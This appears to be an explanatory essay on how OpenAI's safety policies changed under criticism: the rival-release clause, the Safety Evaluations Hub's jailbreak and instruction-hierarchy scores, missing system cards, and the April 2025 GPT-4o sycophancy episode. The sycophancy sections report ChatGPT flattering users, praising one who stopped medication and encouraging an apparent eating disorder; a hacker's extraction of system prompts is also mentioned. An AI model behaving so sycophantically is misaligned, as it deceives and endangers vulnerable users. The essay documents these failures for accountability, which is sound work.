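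### The objections and the press accounts

OpenAI published the clause on 15 April 2025. The best-known objections appeared the next day in the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone", and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats such as advanced AI, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" in a statement Fortune added in an update that same day. Neither comment can have caused the clause, because both appeared after it was published.

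Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This is partly right, since the clause covers Critical capability. But the clause applies only if the rival released its model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then reduce its own safeguards, subject to the conditions, which is different from releasing whatever its rival has released. It can also release a Critical model when no rival has done so, if its own safeguards are good enough.

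OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for Critical models, so it had no level of protection to lower. It also did not say whether a rival's conduct could lift the required halt in development.

Fortune's article introduced the objections with a sentence from OpenAI's announcement but left out the conditions, which OpenAI listed in the next sentence. A reader who knew only the quoted sentence would have thought the clause looser than it was. But Marcus's criticism does not depend on that omission, because OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

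### Where the clause could have come from

People had warned about a race between AI companies long before April 2025, and OpenAI knew the argument. It wrote that it would stay more protective than its rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", a phrase Tegmark used against it a day later. Earlier warnings may therefore have influenced that condition, although the phrase is so common that OpenAI may not have taken it from any particular critic. The warnings do little to explain why OpenAI allowed itself to loosen safeguards, since people who warn about races generally want companies to keep their safeguards even when rivals do not.

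Anthropic's example explains the permission better. A footnote in its October 2024 policy dealt with the same situation.

| Point of comparison | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |
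| Proof | No stated standard | Rigorous confirmation |
| Added risk | Anthropic's own contribution would be small | The adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk |
| Public statement | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including Anthropic's | Acknowledge the adjustment |
| Minimum protection | None stated | More than the rival's, with information to validate the claim |
| Government | Make the case to the US government for regulation | No commitment |

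The reasoning is nearly the same, since both companies treat a safeguard as less valuable once someone else has introduced the risk it guards against. The wording differs, and the two passages share none of the distinctive phrases that showed OpenAI had borrowed from Anthropic on noncompliance. Still, drafters who borrowed from Anthropic's policy elsewhere probably saw the footnote. It is plausible that the clause also came from that policy, but this is undocumented, because OpenAI credited Anthropic only for the two reports.

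Other companies had also made their safeguards depend on what competitors did. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. According to METR's comparison of twelve company policies, Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already enables the attack, Meta could argue that its own does not do so uniquely. OpenAI's clause at least keeps its threshold unchanged and requires an announcement before the safeguards change.

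Competition could explain the timing. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report from the day OpenAI published the revised framework, attributed the change to growing pressure on AI companies to deploy models quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a strong reasoning model that anyone could download, which made it easy to imagine a capable rival with few safeguards. OpenAI gave the growing number of frontier developers as a reason for the revision, but it presented this as a reason to share its thinking and advocate better protection.

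OpenAI's other public explanation came from its safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal, who said in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* that the changes were meant to focus the company's efforts on safeguards against the most severe risks. That could explain much of the rewrite, but it does not mention rivals or explain why OpenAI should need less protection when one of them behaves badly. Rivals' policies and competition together explain the clause reasonably well, and the link between criticism and the permission itself is unsupported.

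### A disclosure or a new exit?

Critics might still have influenced OpenAI's decision to write the clause down. OpenAI made the framework voluntarily and could always have changed it, so in April 2025 it could already lower its standards in response to a reckless rival. On this view, the clause disclosed that power and limited it. In its change log, OpenAI wrote that it would "clarify" its focus on marginal risk, which suggests that the idea was not new inside the company. Outsiders who had asked for openness got a promise that OpenAI would tell them if it lowered its standards for this reason.

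There is also a case for announcing the exception in advance. Competitors may not believe a company that promises to keep expensive safeguards whatever happens, and a reckless competitor could profit from its restraint. If OpenAI can respond, the competitor has less to gain from being reckless. But this deters the competitor only if it cares about losing that advantage. And if several companies have similar clauses, one bad release could give all of them a reason to loosen their safeguards.

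On the other view, OpenAI gave itself a new way around its limit on releases. The 2023 limit applied whatever competitors did, so OpenAI would have had to break or rewrite its policy to release a model above it. Under the clause, it might be able to release a similar model and still comply with the policy. This also matters inside the company, because employees can report violations of the framework, and a properly justified adjustment is not one.

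The second view is a more convincing account of the text. The power to rewrite a rule differs from an exception within it, because a rewrite attracts attention and OpenAI has to defend it. The disclosure view better explains the conditions, especially the promise of public acknowledgement. Demands for openness plausibly contributed to that promise, but there is no record that they did, and Anthropic had already made a similar one.

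### No known use by late 2026

If OpenAI had invoked the clause as written, it would have said so publicly. There is no sign of such a statement as of early December 2026. This is good evidence that OpenAI has not formally used the clause, but little evidence about whether the Safety Advisory Group has given weight to rivals' models under section 4.2, which it could have done without telling anyone.

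The release of Astra was an obvious occasion to use the clause, since protecting a Critical model was burdensome. In its post of 1 September 2026, OpenAI justified the coming release by the strength of its own safeguards and did not cite any competitor's conduct. It had also accepted delays while a major rival carried on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra while Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

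This counts somewhat against Marcus's claim that competitive pressure decides everything at OpenAI. But it did not really test the clause. The trigger had probably not been met, because Anthropic was describing safeguards, not releasing a model without them. OpenAI had also just had the Hugging Face break-in, after which loosening its protections would have been very hard to defend.

OpenAI does not appear to have amended the clause either. In May 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. That framework has no equivalent clause and bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But OpenAI said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the clause stayed in force alongside the new policy. There is no sign yet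 of the revision that OpenAI promised in August.

OpenAI has begun to argue for a different answer to the same problem. Its 2026 policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, called for collective action among the leading companies, together with government measures, to keep safety in step with capability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, a summary from 1 December 2026, OpenAI has since proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate. It argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors. Common thresholds would address that disadvantage by requiring competitors to do more, rather than by letting OpenAI do less, as the clause does. The proposal is much closer to what critics of racing had wanted, but OpenAI did not specify where the first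 threshold would lie or how a company would pass it.

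## The Safety Evaluations Hub

On 14 May 2025, a month after adding the Safeguards Report and the clause on rivals' releases to its written policy, OpenAI opened a public web page of test results for its models. Journalists and former employees had spent the spring complaining about late and missing system cards, and CNBC had published a critical story about AI companies and safety earlier on the day of the launch. The timing makes the page look like a response, but OpenAI's critics had mostly asked for something else.

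### What the page contains

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) covers four families of text-based tests. In the tests of disallowed content, OpenAI asks a model for things like hateful material or illicit advice, and an automatic grader checks whether the answer breaks OpenAI's policies. The grader also checks whether the model carries out harmless requests, since a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything.

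The jailbreak tests use prompts from human testers and StrongReject, an academic collection of known attacks. To measure hallucinations (factual errors), OpenAI asks the model short questions about general facts (SimpleQA) and people (PersonQA) without letting it search the web. The last family, "instruction hierarchy", tests whether a model given conflicting instructions obeys the system message first, then the developer who built the product, and then the user.

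Visitors can choose a test and compare models on it. Scores run from 0 to 1, and eWeek's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is 'Making AI Models More Secure'* (2025) reported these ranges at launch:

| Test | What a high score means | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | The model gives no unsafe answer | About 0.99 for most |
| Harmless requests | The model complies | 0.65 to 0.80 |
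| StrongReject | The model withstands the most effective known attacks | 0.23 to 0.85 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | The model withstands testers' prompts | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| SimpleQA | The model gets general facts right | 0.09 to 0.59 |
| PersonQA | The model gets facts about people right | 0.17 to 0.70 |
| System against user | The model obeys the system message | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| System against developer | The model obeys the system message | 0.55 to 0.93 |
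| Developer against user | The model obeys the developer | 0.15 to 0.77 |

The two jailbreak scores are hard to compare. For StrongReject, OpenAI counts only the most effective tenth of the attack techniques on each prompt. If there were forty techniques, a score of 0.23 would measure the model against only the four that worked best, so it does not mean that 77 per cent of all attacks succeeded. The scoring may explain much of the gap that led eWeek to conclude that the models resist human attackers better than automated ones.

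Few of these tests were new. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, already used the same two scores for harmful and harmless requests. The hub added a comparison across models, and OpenAI said it would share results there "on an ongoing basis", whereas a system card describes a model at launch. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*, reported that OpenAI intended to update the page with "major model updates", but the company set no schedule. OpenAI also called the results a "snapshot" and told readers to consider them alongside its system cards and Preparedness assessments.

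The page included no Preparedness tests, so it did not show how close a model was to the High or Critical threshold. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, mistakenly described the hub as an outline of how OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* raised the more basic problem that OpenAI both runs the tests and chooses which results to publish.

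### The missing card for GPT-4.1

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 only to developers, through its programming interface. The model beat some of OpenAI's existing models on programming tests, but it came without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would not be one, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", meaning it was not among the most advanced (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

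Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main tool for transparency, but that publishing them was still voluntary. Before a 2023 summit in Britain, OpenAI had called them "a key part" of its approach to accountability. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, thought GPT-4.1's better performance made a report more necessary, because more sophisticated models can pose higher risks.

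The complaint followed earlier problems with OpenAI's system cards. OpenAI had published GPT-4o's card only after releasing the model, and in December 2024 it drew criticism because its card for o1 gave results for a different version from the one it deployed. It also launched deep research, a tool that investigates questions on the web, weeks before publishing OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). According to that card, OpenAI had tested the tool before launch.

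OpenAI defended its decision on GPT-4.1 a month later. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, wrote that the model brought no new modalities or ways of interacting and did not surpass o3 in intelligence, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* (2025) reported. This is a reasonable argument about severe harm, because OpenAI had tested o3 and had not put it at the High threshold, so a weaker model was probably below it too.

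It is a poor argument about everyday safety, because a weaker model can be easier to manipulate. On the hub, GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 on harmful requests and 0.96 on human-written jailbreaks, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025). That was the lowest score in the range, below o3 and even GPT-4o mini. The critics therefore had a better argument for a GPT-4.1 card than they had in April.

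### CNBC's questions and the launch date

CNBC interviewed more than a dozen AI professionals for *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* (2025), and they described a shift from research towards products. The story reported that companies were taking shortcuts in safety testing. It mentioned GPT-4.1's missing report, the mismatched tests of o1, and o3's tendency to hallucinate more than twice as often as o1.

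The published story cannot have led OpenAI to create the hub, because the hub opened later the same day with results for many models. CNBC's questions might have, because OpenAI received them earlier. *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and 'illicit advice'* reported that CNBC had contacted the companies "well before" publication. Heidecke also told CNBC in an interview that OpenAI had tested near-final versions of o1, and he conceded that it had missed a chance to explain the difference more clearly.

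If the questions reached OpenAI two weeks before the launch, the timing would not show whether they prompted the hub. Two weeks may have been long enough to make the page, since OpenAI already had the tests, the automatic grader and many of the scores, but OpenAI could also have begun the work months earlier. The hub's content is also weak evidence. It covers hallucinations and jailbreaks, which CNBC's story also discussed, but OpenAI would probably have included them anyway because it was reusing tests from its system cards.

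The date is more suggestive. If the page was ready and OpenAI could have opened it on any of twenty working days, a randomly chosen day had a one in twenty chance of being the day of CNBC's story. Meta, which the story criticised for sidelining its research lab, announced new work from that lab on the same day. The work included joint research with a hospital foundation, which Meta can hardly have arranged in response to a reporter's email. If Meta was responding to the story, it did so by timing the announcement of existing work, and OpenAI could have done the same.

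But OpenAI had another reason to choose that Wednesday, because it was also adding GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. This would bring a model without a system card to a far larger audience, and OpenAI opened the hub, which included GPT-4.1's scores, earlier that day. By the same arithmetic, the chance of this coincidence was also one in twenty, but it is easier to explain because OpenAI controlled both dates and did not control CNBC's. CNBC's inquiry plausibly affected the launch date. The claim that it led OpenAI to create the hub is unsupported unless someone finds evidence that OpenAI started work on the hub after hearing from CNBC.

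### Scores in place of reports

The complaints about system cards are a more likely cause. They began well before the hub launched, and journalists had raised them with OpenAI directly. OpenAI described the hub as part of an effort "to communicate more proactively about safety", which comes close to admitting that it had not been proactive enough.

Still, the hub only loosely matched what the critics had asked for. They wanted a full report on each important model when OpenAI released it, including any tests for dangerous capabilities. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI published a few scores, a month late, and nothing new about severe harm. In May 2026, its safety page listed system cards for releases from shortly before and after GPT-4.1 but none for GPT-4.1 itself, according to a copy of the text recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies.

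Google's response to a similar complaint was closer to what critics wanted, because it published the missing document, while OpenAI published something different. On 2 April 2025, CNBC asked Google why its new model, Gemini 2.5, had no model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. Google replied that one was coming, published an incomplete version on 16 April and added its dangerous-capability evaluations on 28 April. Google may already have been writing the card when CNBC asked, so the question may not have caused any of this.

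Criticism of the missing cards plausibly led OpenAI to open the hub, but the evidence is fairly weak. A company that only wanted good publicity might have chosen the same tests, since it already had them and its models did very well on some. But it would probably have left out GPT-4.1's StrongReject score and the SimpleQA results, where some models hallucinated on as many as 86 per cent of questions.

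### Upkeep and a second hub

OpenAI revised the hub at least once. By February 2026, the tutorial *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub* described a newer set of multi-turn tests called "Production Benchmarks" and a verified version of SimpleQA, neither of which was on the page at launch. It is unclear how many other updates OpenAI made, or whether it updated the page for every major model. The page needed new tests. OpenAI wrote in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 that its models performed almost perfectly on the standard disallowed-content test, so the test no longer gave a useful signal of small changes.

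OpenAI now covers its current models on a second site, the Deployment Safety Hub, which its main safety page already linked to in May 2026. The site's front page, *Deployment safety*, lists recent system cards and their updates, which include the Preparedness results that the first hub left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has sections on safeguards and on all three of the framework's capability areas.

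OpenAI also publishes everyday safety tests on the hub for fairly small releases. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026) covers jailbreaks, hallucinations, health and honesty towards users for an October update to two existing models. OpenAI might have published no card for that update if it had followed the reasoning it applied to GPT-4.1. It also adds to cards after release. Nineteen days after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI (2026) added results from newer versions of its alignment tests.

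This is much closer to what Adler and Woodside wanted than the original hub was. They and other critics plausibly contributed to it, but more than a year had passed, and OpenAI by then also had legal reasons to publish.

Comparing models over time, which was the original hub's main attraction, remains difficult. In an August 2026 card, OpenAI warned that readers should generally not compare new scores directly with those in older cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It printed an earlier model's scores next to the new model's, so readers can compare neighbouring models but not models across several years.

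### Pro models without their own cards

OpenAI has published cards for its main models more punctually since the hub opened. The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking came out on the model's release day in March 2026, and on 3 September OpenAI released Astra with its card and a separate summary, *Safety overview* (2026). Most gaps that critics have found since then concern the "Pro" versions, which run the same underlying model as the ordinary versions but use more computing power per answer, working on several attempts in parallel.

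The extra attempts can matter for safety. If a model solves a hard biology problem on 30 per cent of independent attempts, it will solve it at least once in five attempts 83 per cent of the time. A system that can recognise the right answer will then give it to the user, so tests of the ordinary version would understate what the Pro version can do.

When OpenAI released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the card for o3. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would be similar, "they should just say that". In August 2025, OpenAI explained in the GPT-5 card that it had not rerun its safety tests on the Pro version because the ordinary version's results were "strong proxies". It made an exception for biology, where the ordinary version was already near the High threshold and extra computing power could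 raise the score. The explanation closely matches Brundage's request, so a link is plausible, though a careful writer might have included it anyway.

The problem returned with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) describe discovering it after they mistakenly spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the ordinary version. Pro did considerably better, and they could find no published safety results to check this against. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, but objected to the precedent. They later added a correction saying that Pro was probably not a separate model, after readers pointed out OpenAI's earlier explanations, but kept their recommendation that outsiders test such systems quickly after release.

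In its card for GPT-5.5 the following month, OpenAI again treated the ordinary version's results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's, but said it had tested Pro separately where the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. The post may have encouraged OpenAI to be explicit about this, but OpenAI had followed nearly the same approach with GPT-5 seven months before the post appeared.

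## Model behaviour as a reason to stop a launch

Less than three weeks before the hub opened, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. It then promised that faults in a model's behaviour, including its personality, would be enough to stop future launches. This is the clearest case of OpenAI acknowledging a rule change after a public outcry, although the rule is not part of the Preparedness Framework.

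### The update of 25 April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT had become sycophantic, meaning it told them what they wanted to hear.

Some of ChatGPT's replies were funny, and others were alarming. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) mention that it told a user who asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that when another user pretended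 to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, ChatGPT wrote lines praising hunger.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the update was a mistake. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator compared the prompts from before and after, and Fortune (2025) reported that the old one included the instruction to "match the user's vibe". On Monday, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

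The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the Times that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead names a version from November 2024, but the Times is probably right because it interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

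OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" and was delighted that OpenAI had published a much fuller account on 2 May.

### How the update passed review

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers, and adjusting the models to write answers that score higher. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

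An example with invented numbers shows how that can go wrong. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 from users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90 per cent of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6. Each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thought they had together weakened the main signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

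Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no deployment test measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. This kind of test can't detect a fault that users enjoy. The users who got the new version liked it and, according to four employees who spoke to the Times, were more likely to come back to it every day.

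The only warning came from experts who talked to the model at length, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI chose its measurements over their impressions and launched the update, which it later described as "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion took place outside the formal test reports, and OpenAI admitted that its staff had been discussing the risk "for a while". But the employees' account makes the decision to launch look considerably worse.

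Outsiders found it hard to excuse OpenAI for not testing for sycophancy. OpenAI's own Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, prohibited sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, later wrote that checking for it costs less than $10 in computing power.

### What OpenAI promised on 2 May

OpenAI's central promise was to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as "blocking concerns". It committed to stopping a launch based on indirect measurements or qualitative evidence, even if the A/B tests looked good. Someone would have to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch.

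OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and give hands-on testing more weight. It said it would improve its automated tests, A/B tests and checks on whether models follow the Model Spec, and would release some updates to volunteers first. It would also announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations, because it had barely announced this one.

OpenAI did not say how bad a fault had to be to stop a launch, or who could insist on stopping one. A team that dislikes a model's tone therefore has a stronger argument than before for stopping its launch, but cannot veto it.

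### Complaints, warnings and the failure itself

Accounts of the episode tend to merge three possible causes of the new rule: the model's failure, testers' earlier warnings that something was wrong, and the public's complaints.

The failure alone could explain the new tests. A company that has to withdraw a product usually adds a check for whatever went wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that work on sycophancy tests was already under way and only needed speeding up.

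The failed launch alone doesn't explain OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence. If no tester had objected, OpenAI would have learned that it lacked a test, but not that it should sometimes trust its testers over its measurements. OpenAI itself wrote that the testers' assessments "were hinting at something important" and deserved closer attention, so the link between the internal warnings and this part of the rule is documented. However, the testers were staff doing their jobs, and their warning changed nothing until the launch had gone wrong in public.

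The complaints best explain why OpenAI acted so quickly, and perhaps why it recognised a failure at all, since the measurements it had relied on were favourable. OpenAI wrote that it spent the weekend watching early usage and internal signals, "including user feedback", and it thanked everyone who had spoken up about the flattery. These statements document a link between the complaints and the rollback.

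It is less certain that the complaints also led to the rule. GG offers a rough comparison, because it was also sycophantic, but OpenAI left it in place for about a month and then returned to it. The Times describes no similar revolt over GG. If a sycophantic model were enough to change OpenAI's rules, GG should have done so already. But the April update was evidently worse, which could explain both the outcry and the response. OpenAI very plausibly would not have made the rule in May 2025 without the outcry, but the people complaining wanted the flattery to stop, and few had asked for a rule about launches.

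### A rule outside the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's account of its review process listed the tests for "frontier risk", such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, separately from the checks on behaviour, and OpenAI runs the frontier tests only on models that might be at the frontier. The new rule changed the general safety review but did not add to the three categories that OpenAI tracks under the framework, and it does not require a Capabilities Report or a decision by the Safety Advisory Group. The rule is therefore good evidence that criticism can change how OpenAI releases models, but only partial evidence that it can change preparedness practice.

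Georgetown Law lists several moves that had worried safety experts, including OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the framework ten days before the flattering update came out. But the persuasion category would probably not have stopped the April update, because it mainly covered a model's ability to change people's minds, and the updated model mostly agreed with what they already thought.

The boundary has since become less clear. When OpenAI advertised for a new Head of Preparedness in December 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned models' effect on mental health alongside their growing ability to find security flaws, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’*, but he did not announce a new category.

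### Scores since the rule

OpenAI published its first sycophancy scores in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), three months after the episode. OpenAI had scored the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score in training. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users.

A week before the card came out, Georgetown Law had complained in a brief that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had arranged no independent check. The brief can hardly have prompted the card's sycophancy scores, because OpenAI must have done the training and testing earlier. The scores also address only part of the complaint, since OpenAI produced them itself. A model trained to lower its sycophancy score may also partly learn to flatter in ways the grader misses. Georgetown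 Law cites experts who expected this subtler sycophancy.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the standard tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm, would also cover emotional reliance and other mental-health emergencies. The company kept this promise for at least the next release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published sixteen days later, reports scores for both additions and describes them as part of the review before deployment.

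The table gives the main results from these cards and from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), the latter of which covers an August 2026 update. Higher is better for every score except sycophancy.

| Release | Test | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 |
| GPT-5 update, October 2025 | Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
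| GPT-5 update, October 2025 | Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Emotional reliance | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Mental health | 0.944 | 0.883 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Emotional reliance, simulated users | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Mental health, simulated users | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm, simulated users | 0.967 | 0.901 |

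OpenAI builds these tests around cases that its existing models handle badly, so a score of 0.273 does not mean that ChatGPT gave bad answers in most real conversations about mental health. The tests also change, and the October model's mental-health score is 0.926 in one card and 0.944 in the next.

The October improvement was large. Clinicians who compared answers found a smaller one, judging that the updated model gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which gives some idea of how hard it is to set a pass mark for behaviour.

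GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the model it replaced. Its failure rate roughly doubled on the mental-health test, from 5.6 to 11.7 per cent, and rose about fourfold on emotional reliance, from 1.4 to 5.5 per cent. OpenAI launched it anyway and said it would keep investigating. It had some grounds for this, because the new model was still far better than the August model and early data from real use were mixed.

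OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to the Times. A linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as "more conversational". Nothing shows that the push for users caused the lower scores, but the rule was supposed to settle this kind of conflict.

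The August 2026 update is a closer test of the promise. By then OpenAI was using simulated users who adapt to the model's answers over a long conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on self-harm was 9.9 per cent, three times the June model's 3.3 per cent, and OpenAI called the decline in performance statistically significant. It still released the model because trials with real users had not shown more undesirable answers.

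In May 2025 OpenAI promised not to let good A/B results override other warnings. Its 2026 trial differed from the earlier tests because it looked for harmful answers as well as what users preferred. But harmful answers are rare, so a trial can easily miss an increase. OpenAI has estimated that 0.05 per cent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, which is about 50 in a trial of 100,000 messages. If the share of bad replies to those messages tripled from 2 to 6 per cent, OpenAI would see three bad replies instead of one, a difference that could be chance. OpenAI did not publish the size of its trial, and it had warned in the GPT-5.1 card that such trials have wide error bars.

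Neither the GPT-5.1 card nor the August 2026 card has a section on sycophancy, the fault that led to the rule. OpenAI had promised to test for sycophancy but not that it would publish every result, so the omission doesn't break its commitment. However, outsiders can't track how sycophancy changes from one model to the next.

### The lawsuits and Adler's demand for data

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Raine, a California teenager, had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before taking his own life. PolitiFact reported that seven more parties sued in November. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these with the recently settled claims against Meta. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco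 Focal, 2026) counts 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco by December 2026. These are allegations, and the courts have yet to decide whether OpenAI is liable.

The Raine suit may have sped up the tests that OpenAI added two months later, but OpenAI had begun the work before the suit. In the GPT-5 card, published before the case was filed, OpenAI wrote that it was working with clinicians on ways to measure emotional dependency and mental distress. In the autumn of 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", Gretchen Krueger, who once worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times.

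There is a stronger case that the Raines' lawsuit led to the tests of long conversations. After the Raines sued, OpenAI listed long conversations first among the weaknesses it was working on, and in October it reported that its latest models were over 95 per cent reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford laboratory that tested GPT-5 that month, still found that it missed harmful patterns building up over many exchanges. The 2026 tests with simulated users address that problem directly. In August 2026 OpenAI also published its first separate scores for users under 18, on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. It is plausible that lawsuits and outside research contributed to both changes, though OpenAI has not credited them.

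After Altman announced that OpenAI had "mitigated" the mental-health problems and would allow erotic conversations for adults, Adler called on the company to prove that it had mitigated them. His October 2025 essay for The New York Times, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, proposed regular public reports on mental-health risks, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems.

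OpenAI had just released its first estimates of how many users were in distress. In a given week, about 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Adler called the release a small step and objected that OpenAI had left out the historical comparisons that would show whether things had improved. OpenAI did report that unsatisfactory answers had fallen by 65 to 80 per cent, but not whether more or fewer users were in distress than before.

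His request has had little visible effect. OpenAI now publishes mental-health scores with new models, but it had promised to do so before his essay appeared, and the scores measure how models behave in tests. In its cards of November 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI did not update its estimates of how many users are affected.

### No known case of a blocked launch

There is no public record of OpenAI delaying or stopping a new model because of its personality, deception or hallucinations since it made the rule. The training pauses of 2026 had other causes. The lack of a record is weaker evidence against the rule than it seems, because OpenAI chooses each update from many candidates and can drop one without telling anybody. The flattering version of April 2025 was one of a handful that reached A/B testing, and the public would never have heard of it if OpenAI had rejected it then.

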